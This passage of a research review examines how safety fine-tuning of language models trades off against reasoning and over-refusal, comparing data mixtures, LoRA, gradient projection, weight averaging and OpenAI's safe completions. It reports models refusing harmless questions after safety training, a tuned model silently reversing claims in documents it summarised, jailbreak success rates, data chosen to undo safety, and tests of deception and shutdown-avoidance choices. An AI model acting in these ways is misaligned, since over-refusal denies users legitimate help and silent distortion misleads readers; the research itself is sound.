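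The mixtures that gained the most safety also lost the most general ability. The LIMA mixture had the largest gain and the largest loss, while the OpenOrca mixture had the smallest loss. LIMA has only about 1,000 examples, so unless the team repeated them, safety examples made up a much larger share of that mixture than of the others. The difference may come from the proportions as much as from the quality of the general data.

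The team mixed 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general examples from OpenOrca. Adding more general data reduced the loss of ability, but it also reduced the gain in safety. The next table compares the safety examples alone with the same examples plus 12,000 from OpenOrca. The attack column gives the share of adversarial harmful requests from WildJailbreak that succeeded.

| Model and training data | Successful attacks | MMLU | MATH500 |
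|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 40.05% | 70.43% | 71.2% |
| Safety examples only | 0.05% | 67.22% | 60.4% |
| Mixture | 16.25% | 68.84% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 18.30% | 54.48% | 45.8% |
| Safety examples only | 0.05% | 9.34% | 32.6% |
| Mixture | 15.30% | 63.41% | 42.0% |
| Mistral 7B, before | 56.70% | 56.81% | 10.0% |
| Safety examples only | 0.00% | 6.25% | 0.4% |
| Mixture | 29.35% | 55.50% | 14.4% |

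Mixing in general data had its largest effect on models that had stopped answering. MMLU questions have four options, so scores of 9% and 6% are far below the 25% expected from guessing. Mou and colleagues found that these models often refused harmless instructions. With general data in the mixture, the models answered again. Llama scored higher than its original 54.48%, perhaps because the general examples taught it to answer in a format the scoring program could read. That original score was suspiciously low, since Kim and colleagues measured 68.78% for the same model.

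Qwen2.5, by contrast, still answered MMLU questions almost as well as before but lost 10.8 points in mathematics, and mixing in general data recovered only 1 point. The general data, OpenOrca, may have caused some of the loss, because its answers were written by other models. The published comparison doesn't include a model trained on OpenOrca alone, which would have shown how much.

The loss of safety also depended on the test. For Qwen2.5, mixing raised the share of successful attacks on WildJailbreak from almost zero to 16%, but only to about 2% on two other collections of attacks. The team preferred to train on the safety examples alone with LoRA, which reduced ability less than either kind of full fine-tuning in most of their comparisons.

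*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1 billion parameters. While building it, the developers increased the number of harmful requests behind their refusal examples from 50 to 465 but kept the amount of general data the same. General data fell from about 49% of the mixture to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of such requests. In a later series of runs, safety held up with general data at up to 30% of the mixture but weakened from 40%, while over-refusal kept falling until 50%, so no single proportion was best for both.

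General data can also lack harmless requests that resemble those in the safety data, and a count of examples doesn't reveal this. In the safety data for *How I Aligned Your Model*, almost all short requests beginning with words such as "Write" or "Explain" were paired with refusals, so the researchers added short harmless requests with the same openings, even though the mixture already contained ordinary instructions.

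General data can also make a model less safe. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers chose 100 harmless examples that would move a model's weights in much the same direction as harmful ones. When the model was trained on these examples, more than 70% of attacks succeeded, compared with 13% when it was trained on 100 random examples from the same data.

### Open recipes that include safety data throughout

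Large mixtures seem to avoid most of these losses. For *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants using a broad mixture that included safety examples. When the team removed the safety examples from supervised fine-tuning, most other skills stayed about the same. Five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model with different random seeds had average scores within 0.3 points, so a general loss of 1 point would probably have been visible. Three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model differed by up to 2.6 points, enough to hide such a loss.

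The institute's later recipe, Olmo 3, uses safety data in both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) reused the recipe in *Alignment Pretraining*. They count about 150,000 safety examples among 2.15 million conversations, or 7%, and 26,000 among 270,000 preference pairs, or just under 10%.

A larger share of safety data did not guarantee a safer model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the released 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, the supervised chat model to 3.0% and the final chat model to 3.9%. On another test, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% and then rose to 9.8%. Preference training increased unsafe answers in both the chat and the reasoning versions.

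These checkpoints differ in much more than their safety examples, so comparing them can't show how much the safety data reduced ability. Yoon and colleagues' experiment with 20,000 examples from the Olmo 3 recipe is a cleaner test, but it measured the helpfulness of answers to sensitive-looking prompts, not reasoning.

Models can also get worse at a task while their benchmark scores stay stable. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents that were identical except that some made a claim the model agreed with and others made the opposite claim. They measured how much less often a model accurately reported the claim it disagreed with. For the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, the gap was 3.8 points after supervised fine-tuning without safety data, 6.3 points after fine-tuning with it, and 26.1 points after preference training.

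When the 70-billion-parameter version summarised opposing documents on safety-related subjects, preference training cut the share of faithful summaries from 90.9% to 36.3%. In 46.9% of cases, the model reversed the document's claim without telling the reader. A developer may want a model to challenge dangerous misinformation, but readers can't tell that a claim has been corrected if the model doesn't say it changed it.

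Safety examples seem to account for only part of this problem. When Zahraei and colleagues removed the safety data from a controlled training run, the gap still reached 20.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning contributed 8.7 points and preference training 11.5. They suggest that the preference data penalises faithful summaries of objectionable claims, even when its examples are not labelled as safety data.

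### Adding alignment text before post-training

Developers can also add material about good behaviour before post-training begins. Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with about 1% of the training text consisting of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and acted well. They then asked the models to choose between two actions in scenarios involving deception, power-seeking or avoiding shutdown.

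The base model chose the bad action 45% of the time without the added documents and 9% with them. On questions from sources that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The difference persisted after all the models received the same post-training, based on Olmo 3's. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

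Adding the documents slightly lowered average accuracy on seven general tests after post-training, from 49% to 45%. When the team added them later, the average was 47%, whether they went only into the last tenth of base-model training or into a short extra stage at the end. These late additions used about a tenth as much synthetic text. With the extra stage, the final model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included from the start.

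A late start would fit existing training recipes. *Olmo 3* (2025) already includes a 100-billion-token stage between pretraining and post-training, meant to strengthen skills such as mathematics. Pretraining is expensive, and Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so part of the 2-to-4-point loss could be chance. Their scenarios also test a model's answers about how an AI should act, not whether it refuses a user's harmful request.

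Tice and colleagues did find a gap in the public safety data. Without a system prompt, the model with documents throughout chose the bad action slightly more often after post-training than before. The researchers attribute this to Olmo 3's safety examples, which mostly cover misuse, such as dangerous or toxic requests, rather than deception or power-seeking. This gap makes models less safe but does not make them worse at mathematics.

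The claim that models lose ability because available safety datasets are inadequate is too broad. Public safety data reduced performance only slightly in Tulu 3's mixture and in R1-Distill models trained on STAR-1 alone. But training Llama on 4,000 public safety examples alone lowered its MMLU score below the level of random guessing.

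## Changing fewer weights: the same examples with less loss

Mou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the same 4,000 safety examples in two ways. Full fine-tuning cut its MMLU score from 54.5% to 9.3%. LoRA cut the score only to 53.5%, and still reduced the share of successful WildJailbreak attacks from 18.30% to 0.45%. Because both runs used the same examples, the examples alone can't explain the loss. Poorly restricted weight changes are the most serious alternative explanation, because developers can prevent much of the damage by restricting those changes, without altering the training data.

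### How learning to refuse can damage mathematics

A model has no separate compartment for algebra. Nearly every weight matrix takes part in processing every request, so a change that helps the model refuse can also alter the calculations it uses for mathematics. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss on mathematics problems changes by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{math}}\approx g_{\text{math}}\cdot\Delta\theta$$

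The gradient *g*<sub>math</sub> lists how quickly the loss on mathematics rises as each weight increases. If the safety examples contain no mathematics, nothing keeps the weight change Δθ away from the directions that mathematics depends on. Performance on mathematics drops seriously only if Δθ is large in one of those directions. The product of *g*<sub>math</sub> and Δθ can also be close to zero, or negative, in which case performance improves.

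A developer can use the same examples but take smaller training steps, let the weights change in fewer directions (as LoRA does), or block changes in the directions that would do harm.

### How LoRA limits the change

LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices. If a weight matrix *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, it becomes

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

*B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The developer chooses the rank *r* and a scaling constant α, and training adjusts only *A* and *B*. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 1, LoRA instead trains 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 numbers, or one for every 2,048 original weights. At rank 32, it trains 262,144, or one for every 64.

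At rank 1, *B* is a single column *b* and *A* a single row *a*. For an input *x*, the output of the matrix is then

$$W'x=Wx+\alpha\,b\,(a\cdot x)$$

The number *a*·*x* measures how strongly one feature is present in the input, and LoRA adds the vector *b* to the matrix's output in proportion to that number. If training produces a feature that harmful requests have and algebra problems lack, answers to algebra problems stay the same, but a feature that all requests share would change every answer. LoRA limits how many features can change a matrix's output, but doesn't ensure that those features are specific to harmful requests.

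### Rank-1 training on DirectRefusal

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment with this restriction. They trained three R1-Distill models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal. They gave one copy of each model five passes of full fine-tuning and another copy ten passes of rank-1 LoRA, applied only to the MLP layers, which transform each token's representation separately. They tested the models after every pass, sampling eight answers to each reasoning question and allowing up to 32,768 tokens.

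LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, on both the 310 harmful questions in the StrongREJECT test and BeaverTails. Full fine-tuning clearly lowered accuracy on mathematics, science and programming, while LoRA kept it close to the original. With LoRA, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly, the 8-billion-parameter model lost a little on AIME24, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost a little on programming.

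Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that full fine-tuning changes the weights in many directions that refusing doesn't need. To check, they computed the stable rank of each matrix's change, ΔW:

$$\text{stable rank}(\Delta W)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The singular values σ<sub>i</sub> are the strengths of the change in its independent directions, with σ₁ the largest. A rank-1 change has a stable rank of 1, and a change spread equally over 50 directions has a stable rank of 50. After full fine-tuning of the 14-billion-parameter model, the change in most layers had a stable rank between about 40 and 100. Yet a rank-1 change gave a balance of safety and reasoning as good, or nearly as good, as any higher rank tested. Training only 16 of the 48 layers, in the middle of the model, also worked almost as well as training all of them.

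These measurements are consistent with the suspicion but don't prove it. The team used only one learning rate, 0.00005, for both methods and reported no gentler version of full fine-tuning, so a lower rate might also have prevented some of the loss.

The measured gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA reflects over-refusal as well as lost skill. The standard programming tests begin the model's answer with a sentence introducing the code. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this sentence because it led the fully fine-tuned models to write code when they would otherwise often have refused. They did not test the models on harmless requests that look harmful, which would have shown how much over-refusal remained with LoRA.

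### Why one direction might be enough

To explain when LoRA should work, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a much simpler model, a single matrix *W* that turns inputs into outputs. It starts with the weights Θ<sub>old</sub>, which are perfect for an old task, and then learns a new task whose ideal weights are Θ<sub>new</sub>. The two tasks depend on separate, perpendicular sets of input directions. The loss on the new task is

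$$L_{\text{new}}(W)=s^2\,\lVert P(W-\Theta_{\text{new}})\rVert^2+\sigma^2\,\lVert P^{\perp}W\rVert^2$$

*P* keeps only the directions that the new task uses, and *P*<sup>⊥</sup> keeps the rest. The inputs vary strongly (*s*) along the first directions and weakly (σ) along the others. The first term is the error on the new task. The second term penalises every weight the new task doesn't need, because such weights turn weak noise into wrong output. The old task's weights are exactly the ones penalised, so full fine-tuning run to convergence erases the old task completely, although no training example was about it.

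LoRA can change only *r* directions. Under the theory's assumptions, it first spends them on the new task, where they reduce the loss most, and spends only the surplus on erasing the old one. If the new task needs *r*<sub>new</sub> directions and *r* is at least that large, the loss on the old task is at most about

$$C\cdot\frac{r-r_{\text{new}}}{\text{stable rank}(\Theta_{\text{old}})}$$

where *C* is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Suppose refusing takes one direction and mathematics depends equally on 100. Rank 1 then leaves mathematics almost intact, and rank 4 costs at most about 3% of *C*. If the old skill depends on only three directions, rank 4 can wipe it out.

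LoRA should protect an old skill best when the new skill is simple and the old one is complex. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite earlier studies in which one or a few directions in a model's activations controlled refusal, so safety may well be simple in this sense. They assume that reasoning is complex and following ordinary instructions is less so. To test the prediction, they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to refuse, and measured its performance on three short-answer tests of reading and common sense. On these tests, LoRA no longer gave a good balance of safety and ability.

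That result agrees with the theory, but the chat model was also much smaller than the reasoning models and came from an older family. The researchers didn't measure how many directions either skill uses. The theory also assumes that training continues until it brings no further improvement, while safety tuning usually stops after a few passes.

### Reasoning survives, over-refusal doesn't

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with other methods, including DirectRefusal, using LoRA at rank 32 on two of the matrices in each attention layer. Their results separate the loss of reasoning from over-refusal, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman's results could not. The harmful-answer figures below are averages of the published results on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

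| Model | Reasoning, before → after | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.95% → 40.62% | 5.2% → 83.6% | 62.6% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.87% → 63.98% | 1.2% → 61.6% | 46.6% → 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.47% → 74.29% | 0.8% → 32.0% | 29.8% → 24.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.08% → 77.98% | 0.4% → 37.6% | 26.0% → 18.1% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.77% → 52.87% | 0.0% → 8.4% | 67.0% → 66.4% |
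| R1-Distill-7B | 69.18% → 67.64% | 1.2% → 43.6% | 57.9% → 45.4% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.68% → 62.94% | 0.4% → 50.0% | 52.0% → 21.9% |

Qwen3-1.7B lost less than 1 point of reasoning accuracy, but it went from refusing almost none of XSTest's harmless questions to refusing most of them. Across the seven models, reasoning accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points, while the rate of wrong refusals rose by an average of 44 points, so the two problems must have at least partly different causes. Limiting the weight change can't make up for DirectRefusal's lack of harmless requests.

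SafeChain also lowered reasoning scores by an average of 1.5 points in these seven models. When Huang and colleagues fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal lowered reasoning scores more than four times as much as SafeChain did. LoRA seems to have removed most of DirectRefusal's disadvantage, although Lee and colleagues also trained on far more SafeChain examples than Huang and colleagues did.

Two models, R1-Distill-8B and Qwen3-0.6B, did lose substantial reasoning ability (4.7 and 4.3 points). Their harmful answers also fell the most, by 30 and 32 points. R1-Distill-1.5B kept its reasoning ability but became hardly any safer. So LoRA may preserve ability partly because the model learns less. In the extreme case, Xie and colleagues' plain LoRA run changed neither safety nor reasoning, so it can't show whether LoRA prevents the safety tax.

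The choice of safety test matters here too. After training, R1-Distill-8B gave harmful answers to only 0.6% of StrongREJECT's questions, but to about 32% of the requests in each of the other two tests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman relied mainly on StrongREJECT when they found LoRA as safe as full fine-tuning, so the two methods might differ on harder requests. Lee and colleagues can't settle this because they didn't try full fine-tuning and used different LoRA settings.

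### Disagreement about ordinary chat models

Mou and colleagues contradict the finding that LoRA fails on chat models. They trained three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on safety examples alone. With LoRA, MATH500 accuracy fell by 1.0 point for Qwen2.5 and 0.2 for Llama 3.1, compared with 10.8 and 13.2 points with full fine-tuning. Mistral lost 3.5 points on MMLU with LoRA and 50.6 with full fine-tuning. But LoRA was somewhat less effective at making the models safe. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 7.8% of the time against Qwen2.5 and 7.2% against Mistral, while full fine-tuning stopped practically all of them.

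Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, found the opposite on two of the same models, with LoRA often reducing abilities more than full fine-tuning did. They trained on 10,000 requests with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. The two teams' MMLU results may help explain the disagreement, which can't be due to model size or family because the models were the same. The figures are changes in percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on safety examples only.

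| Team and model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | −3.2 | −1.0 |
| Mou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | −45.1 | −1.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | −1.1 | −2.0 |

The teams report nearly the same results for LoRA but very different results for full fine-tuning. LoRA looks excellent compared with a full fine-tuning run that left Llama unable to answer multiple-choice questions, but slightly harmful compared with one that lowered its score by a single point. Much of the dispute therefore comes from how aggressively each team trained the model it used for comparison.

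The learning rates probably contributed. Sun and colleagues list a rate of 0.000001 for ordinary training and 0.0001 for LoRA. LoRA normally needs a higher rate, but a hundredfold increase may have been too much. When they applied supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, both with LoRA, Llama became almost perfectly safe under attack, but its GPQA score fell to 10.3%. That is far below chance, so the model had probably begun to refuse ordinary questions.

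The studies disagree more about instruction following. Sun and colleagues used IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys verifiable instructions such as a word limit. LoRA lowered Llama's score by 16.1 points and Qwen2.5's by 12.9, compared with 10.2 and 7.0 for full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman would expect instruction following to suffer more than mathematics, because they think it depends on fewer directions. But Mou and colleagues measured the quality of open-ended conversation on a ten-point scale and found almost no change in two models (7.65 to 7.64 and 7.43 to 7.31) and a modest fall in the third (6.55 to 6.20). Testing LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same chat model and examples, each at several learning rates, would show whether the theory or the settings explain these results.

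### Direction matters more than distance

Mou and colleagues found that LoRA preserved more ability than full fine-tuning, even though it changed the weights by a larger total amount in most layers. This suggests that LoRA doesn't work simply by changing the weights less, so they compared directions. A weight matrix responds most strongly to certain directions in its input, and so does the change that training adds to it. The team measured the overlap between these two sets of directions, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. In the layers where the overlap was greatest, it was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

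Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have an overlap of about 0.016, so the low figure for LoRA is not very remarkable. It is more striking that full fine-tuning made changes so closely aligned with directions the model already used heavily.

LoRA also changed the models' internal activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless instructions, and more on attempts to trick the model. Safety may be unusually easy to add with LoRA. When Mou and colleagues used it to train Llama on 4,000 finance or programming examples, the model lost more general ability than it had with safety examples, and the changes overlapped more with its existing weights.

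Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that LoRA's changes overlapped less with the largest existing weights in most parts of their 14-billion-parameter model, though sometimes only slightly less. They then tried to reduce the overlap further. The best variant improved results on mathematics, science and one programming test but slightly worsened them on another programming test. Overlap is evidently only a rough guide to which changes do damage.

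### Projecting the safety update away from other abilities

Gradient projection tries to identify the damaging directions directly. Sun and colleagues compute a gradient on a few general questions and remove from each safety update whatever points along it. If *U* contains perpendicular unit vectors that span the general gradients, the projected safety gradient is

$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}}=g_{\text{safe}}-U\left(U^{\top}g_{\text{safe}}\right)$$

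Take an invented model with only two weights. The gradient of its mathematics loss is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of its safety loss is (−1, 0). Training moves against the safety gradient, so with a learning rate of 0.1 an ordinary step adds (0.1, 0) to the weights. For the projected step, the overlap of the two gradients is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.6, and removing it gives

$$(-1,\,0)-(-0.6)\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(-0.64,\,0.48)$$

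| Step | Change in the weights | Change in safety loss | Change in mathematics loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.100, 0.000) | −0.100 | +0.060 |
| Projected | (0.064, −0.048) | −0.064 | 0.000 |

The projected step makes 64% as much progress on safety as the unprojected step and, to a first approximation, doesn't change performance on mathematics. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, nothing would remain after the projection and the model couldn't learn safety at all. The method also discards any part of the update that would have improved performance on mathematics.

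Sun and colleagues used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, which gave them two directions to protect in a model with billions of weights. They recomputed these directions every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the kind of training, because the gradients change as the model changes. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 7B after supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. SimpleQA tests knowledge of obscure facts, and even this model's best score on it is very low.

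| Training | Safety under attack (StrongREJECT score) | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 44.8 | 64.3% | 3.3% | 73.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 95.5 | 51.9% | 0.5% | 72.1% |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 29.4% | 0.0% | 64.8% |
| With 10,000 general examples added | 73.2 | 56.9% | 3.5% | 70.9% |
| Averaged with the original model | 73.4 | 60.4% | 1.6% | 72.9% |
| Gradient projection | 97.1 | 64.0% | 3.0% | 70.6% |

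Projection restored almost all of the lost instruction following and factual accuracy without reducing safety, but the MMLU score was 1.5 points lower than after ordinary full fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, projection recovered more than half of the IFEval loss but lowered safety under attack by about 5 points.

A related method works on a layer's inputs. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, run 1,000 general questions on common sense, mathematics and programming through the original model and collect the inputs that each weight matrix receives, as the columns of a matrix *K*. If a change Δ satisfies Δ*K* = 0, then

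$$(W+\Delta)K=WK+\Delta K=WK$$

and the matrix gives the same output as before for all of those inputs. In the two-weight example, suppose every mathematics input points along (0.6, 0.8). Adding (0.064, −0.048) to the weights then changes the output by 0.6 × 0.064 − 0.8 × 0.048 = 0. Real inputs use every direction at least a little, so Niu and colleagues block only the directions that the general questions use above a chosen threshold. The guarantee is therefore approximate.

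Niu and colleagues combined this projection with reinforcement learning, with rewards from an automatic safety classifier, and presented the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model.

| Model | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval win rate |
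|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 74.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 7.5% | 34.2% | 75.4% | 27.6% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 0.2% | 16.8% | 76.4% | 27.1% | 93.2% |

The most useful comparison uses the same training data and reward throughout. Unrestricted reinforcement learning made the models safe, but they lost a lot of ability. Adding a KL penalty preserved their abilities but removed much of the safety gain. Projection kept most of both, although it moved the weights further than either alternative. A KL penalty discourages every change in the answers, including the change from complying to refusing, while projection restricts only changes that affect the general questions.

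Projection still involves a trade-off between ability and safety. When Niu and colleagues raised the number of general questions from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more ability but became less safe, because fewer directions were free for learning to refuse. Neither team measured over-refusal. Sun and colleagues used only the harmful half of XSTest, and Niu and colleagues' reward classifier judged only whether an answer was safe. Both teams worked with chat models, so it is still unclear whether projection would protect a reasoning model's long chains of thought.

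### Averaging the weights before and after

The oldest of these remedies leaves training alone and corrects the weights afterwards. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin and colleagues averaged a model's weights from before and after human-feedback training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

The result is the original model when λ is 0 and the tuned model when λ is 1. The paper's explanation comes from a theory of classifiers. When two tasks are similar, the two versions of the model rely on different features that serve a common purpose, and their average can use both. When the tasks have nothing in common, averaging helps less.

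Sun and colleagues tried averaging on safety-tuned models, and the resulting scores were somewhat better than the midpoints between the scores before and after safety tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B, safety tuning had raised the score for safety under attack from 56.6 to 99.9 and lowered IFEval from 67.3% to 43.3%. The averaged model scored 83.3 on safety and 62.1% on IFEval, compared with midpoints of 78.2 and 55.3%. Averaging recovered almost four fifths of the lost ability and kept about three fifths of the added safety. For Qwen2.5, both scores were only 2 to 3 points above the midpoint. Averaging requires no examples or further training, but a developer who can't accept the lost safety will need another method.

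### Why the data can still be at fault

None of these results shows that the safety examples were harmless. The damage depends on both the examples, which determine how training pushes the weights, and the training method, which determines which of those changes take effect. A developer can therefore prevent much of it by changing either one. Having the model rewrite DirectRefusal prevented much of the damage in Xie and colleagues' full fine-tuning, and LoRA prevented most of it in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's models without changing the examples.

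LoRA also doesn't protect a model from every set of examples. In Lee and colleagues' LoRA experiments, Qwen3-1.7B lost less than 1 point of reasoning accuracy when trained on DirectRefusal but 22.6 points when trained on examples written by R1-Distill-1.5B. The amount of training also differed, but both cases used LoRA, so the restriction on the weights can't explain the difference in damage.

The data matter even in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory. Full fine-tuning erases the old task because the new examples contain only faint noise in the directions that the old task uses. If the training set also included examples of the old task, the weights Θ<sub>old</sub> + Θ<sub>new</sub> would fit both tasks almost perfectly, and full fine-tuning could learn them. In this model, limiting the rank makes up for the lack of old-task examples.

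Gradient projection needs its own data, a few hundred or thousand general questions that identify what to protect, and it protects only what those questions cover. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with preference training, Qwen2.5's score on SimpleQA fell from 3.33% to 1.57% without projection. With projection, the score was 3.17% when the protected direction was computed from truthful answers, but only 1.94% when it was computed from helpful answers. A developer still has to decide in advance which abilities the examples should cover, just as when mixing general data into the safety set.

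## Losses that better examples would not remove

Some losses come from the goal of the safety training itself. If a developer wants a model to withhold certain information, people with a good reason to ask for it won't get it either, however good the training examples are. But a model doesn't have to get worse at algebra to refuse harmful requests, so better examples or gentler training might prevent that loss.

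### When honest and harmful users ask the same question

A request is dual-use if the answer could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave two such prompts about setting off fireworks to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained either to comply or to refuse. Both prompts asked for the same details of an electrical firing circuit. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began by asking how to light the material from a distance. Either prompt could have come from a technician planning a display or from someone building a bomb.

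Suppose 1,000 people send exactly the same request, of whom 990 are honest and 10 mean harm. A full answer is worth 1 unit to each honest user and lets each harmful user do *H* units of damage. A general answer without the practical details is worth 0.6 to each honest user and allows 5% of the damage. A refusal is worth nothing to anyone. The totals are then

$$\text{full}=990-10H,\qquad \text{general}=594-0.5H,\qquad \text{refusal}=0$$

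| Damage per harmful user (*H*) | Full answer | General answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 890 | 589 | 0 |
| 100 | −10 | 544 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −19,010 | −406 | 0 |

The full answer is best when *H* is below about 42, refusal is best when *H* is above 1,188, and the general answer is best in between. When *H* is 100, the developer should choose the general answer, although it gives honest users 396 units less than the full one. No training set can recover those 396 units, because the model responds only to the text it receives and all 1,000 people sent the same text.

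Bad examples can still increase the loss. If they taught the model to refuse this request outright, honest users would lose another 594 units. A developer can reduce the loss by learning more about the users, for instance by vetting professionals and giving them a less restricted model. Nobody knows *H* or the share of harmful users very well, so careful developers could reasonably choose different rules.

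### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI now trains its models to give roughly the kind of general answer in this example. Its earlier method taught a model to decide whether to comply or refuse based on the request. Safe-completion training, which the company introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is based on whether the answer is safe.

Training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a request together with OpenAI's safety policy and chooses between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without seeing the policy. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, separate graders score each answer's helpfulness *h* and safety *s* from 0 to 1, and the reward is

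$$r=h\cdot s$$

Suppose a full answer to a dual-use request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a general answer scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Multiplying each pair gives rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general answer. If the grader gave the full answer 0.7 for safety, its reward would be 0.7 and the model would learn to give that instead. The result depends heavily on how severely the grader treats borderline content.

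Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, with otherwise identical training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful than the other version's on harmless and dual-use prompts, and more than one point more helpful on malicious ones, on a scale from 1 to 4.

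The gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scoring scale, which gives 1 point for a bare refusal, 2 for safety advice, and up to 3 for suitable alternatives. A model trained to add advice to its refusals will score higher even if the user didn't want the advice.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the others, and the share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower with safe completion. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer in 30%; the rest were ties.

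GPT-5 had similar advantages over o3, but the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

A better training method can evidently make a model both safer and more helpful than refusal training does. Some of the gain may come from OpenAI's policy, which it loosened as part of the change to allow broad overviews of subjects such as how car thieves work. The experiments did not test mathematics or programming, so they concern over-refusal and thin answers, not the safety tax.

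Safe completions also remove only part of the loss. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the fireworks prompt that o3 had answered, it withheld every number. It offered the relevant safety standards, a checklist of questions for the manufacturer and a circuit template for the user to fill in, so an honest technician would have learned less from it than from o3's answer.

Other researchers have tried to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model towards adding explanations and alternatives without changing which requests it refuses.

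### Removing hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, went further in October 2026 and reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of restricting the use of that ability. The model is open, and a developer has little control over an open model after its release, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out. Users can remove refusals from such a model, as several of the experiments above did, but they can't easily restore a skill it never learned.

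*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot found its model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. The company traced this to security material in the general training text and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both but kept general coding tasks.

It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained on the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

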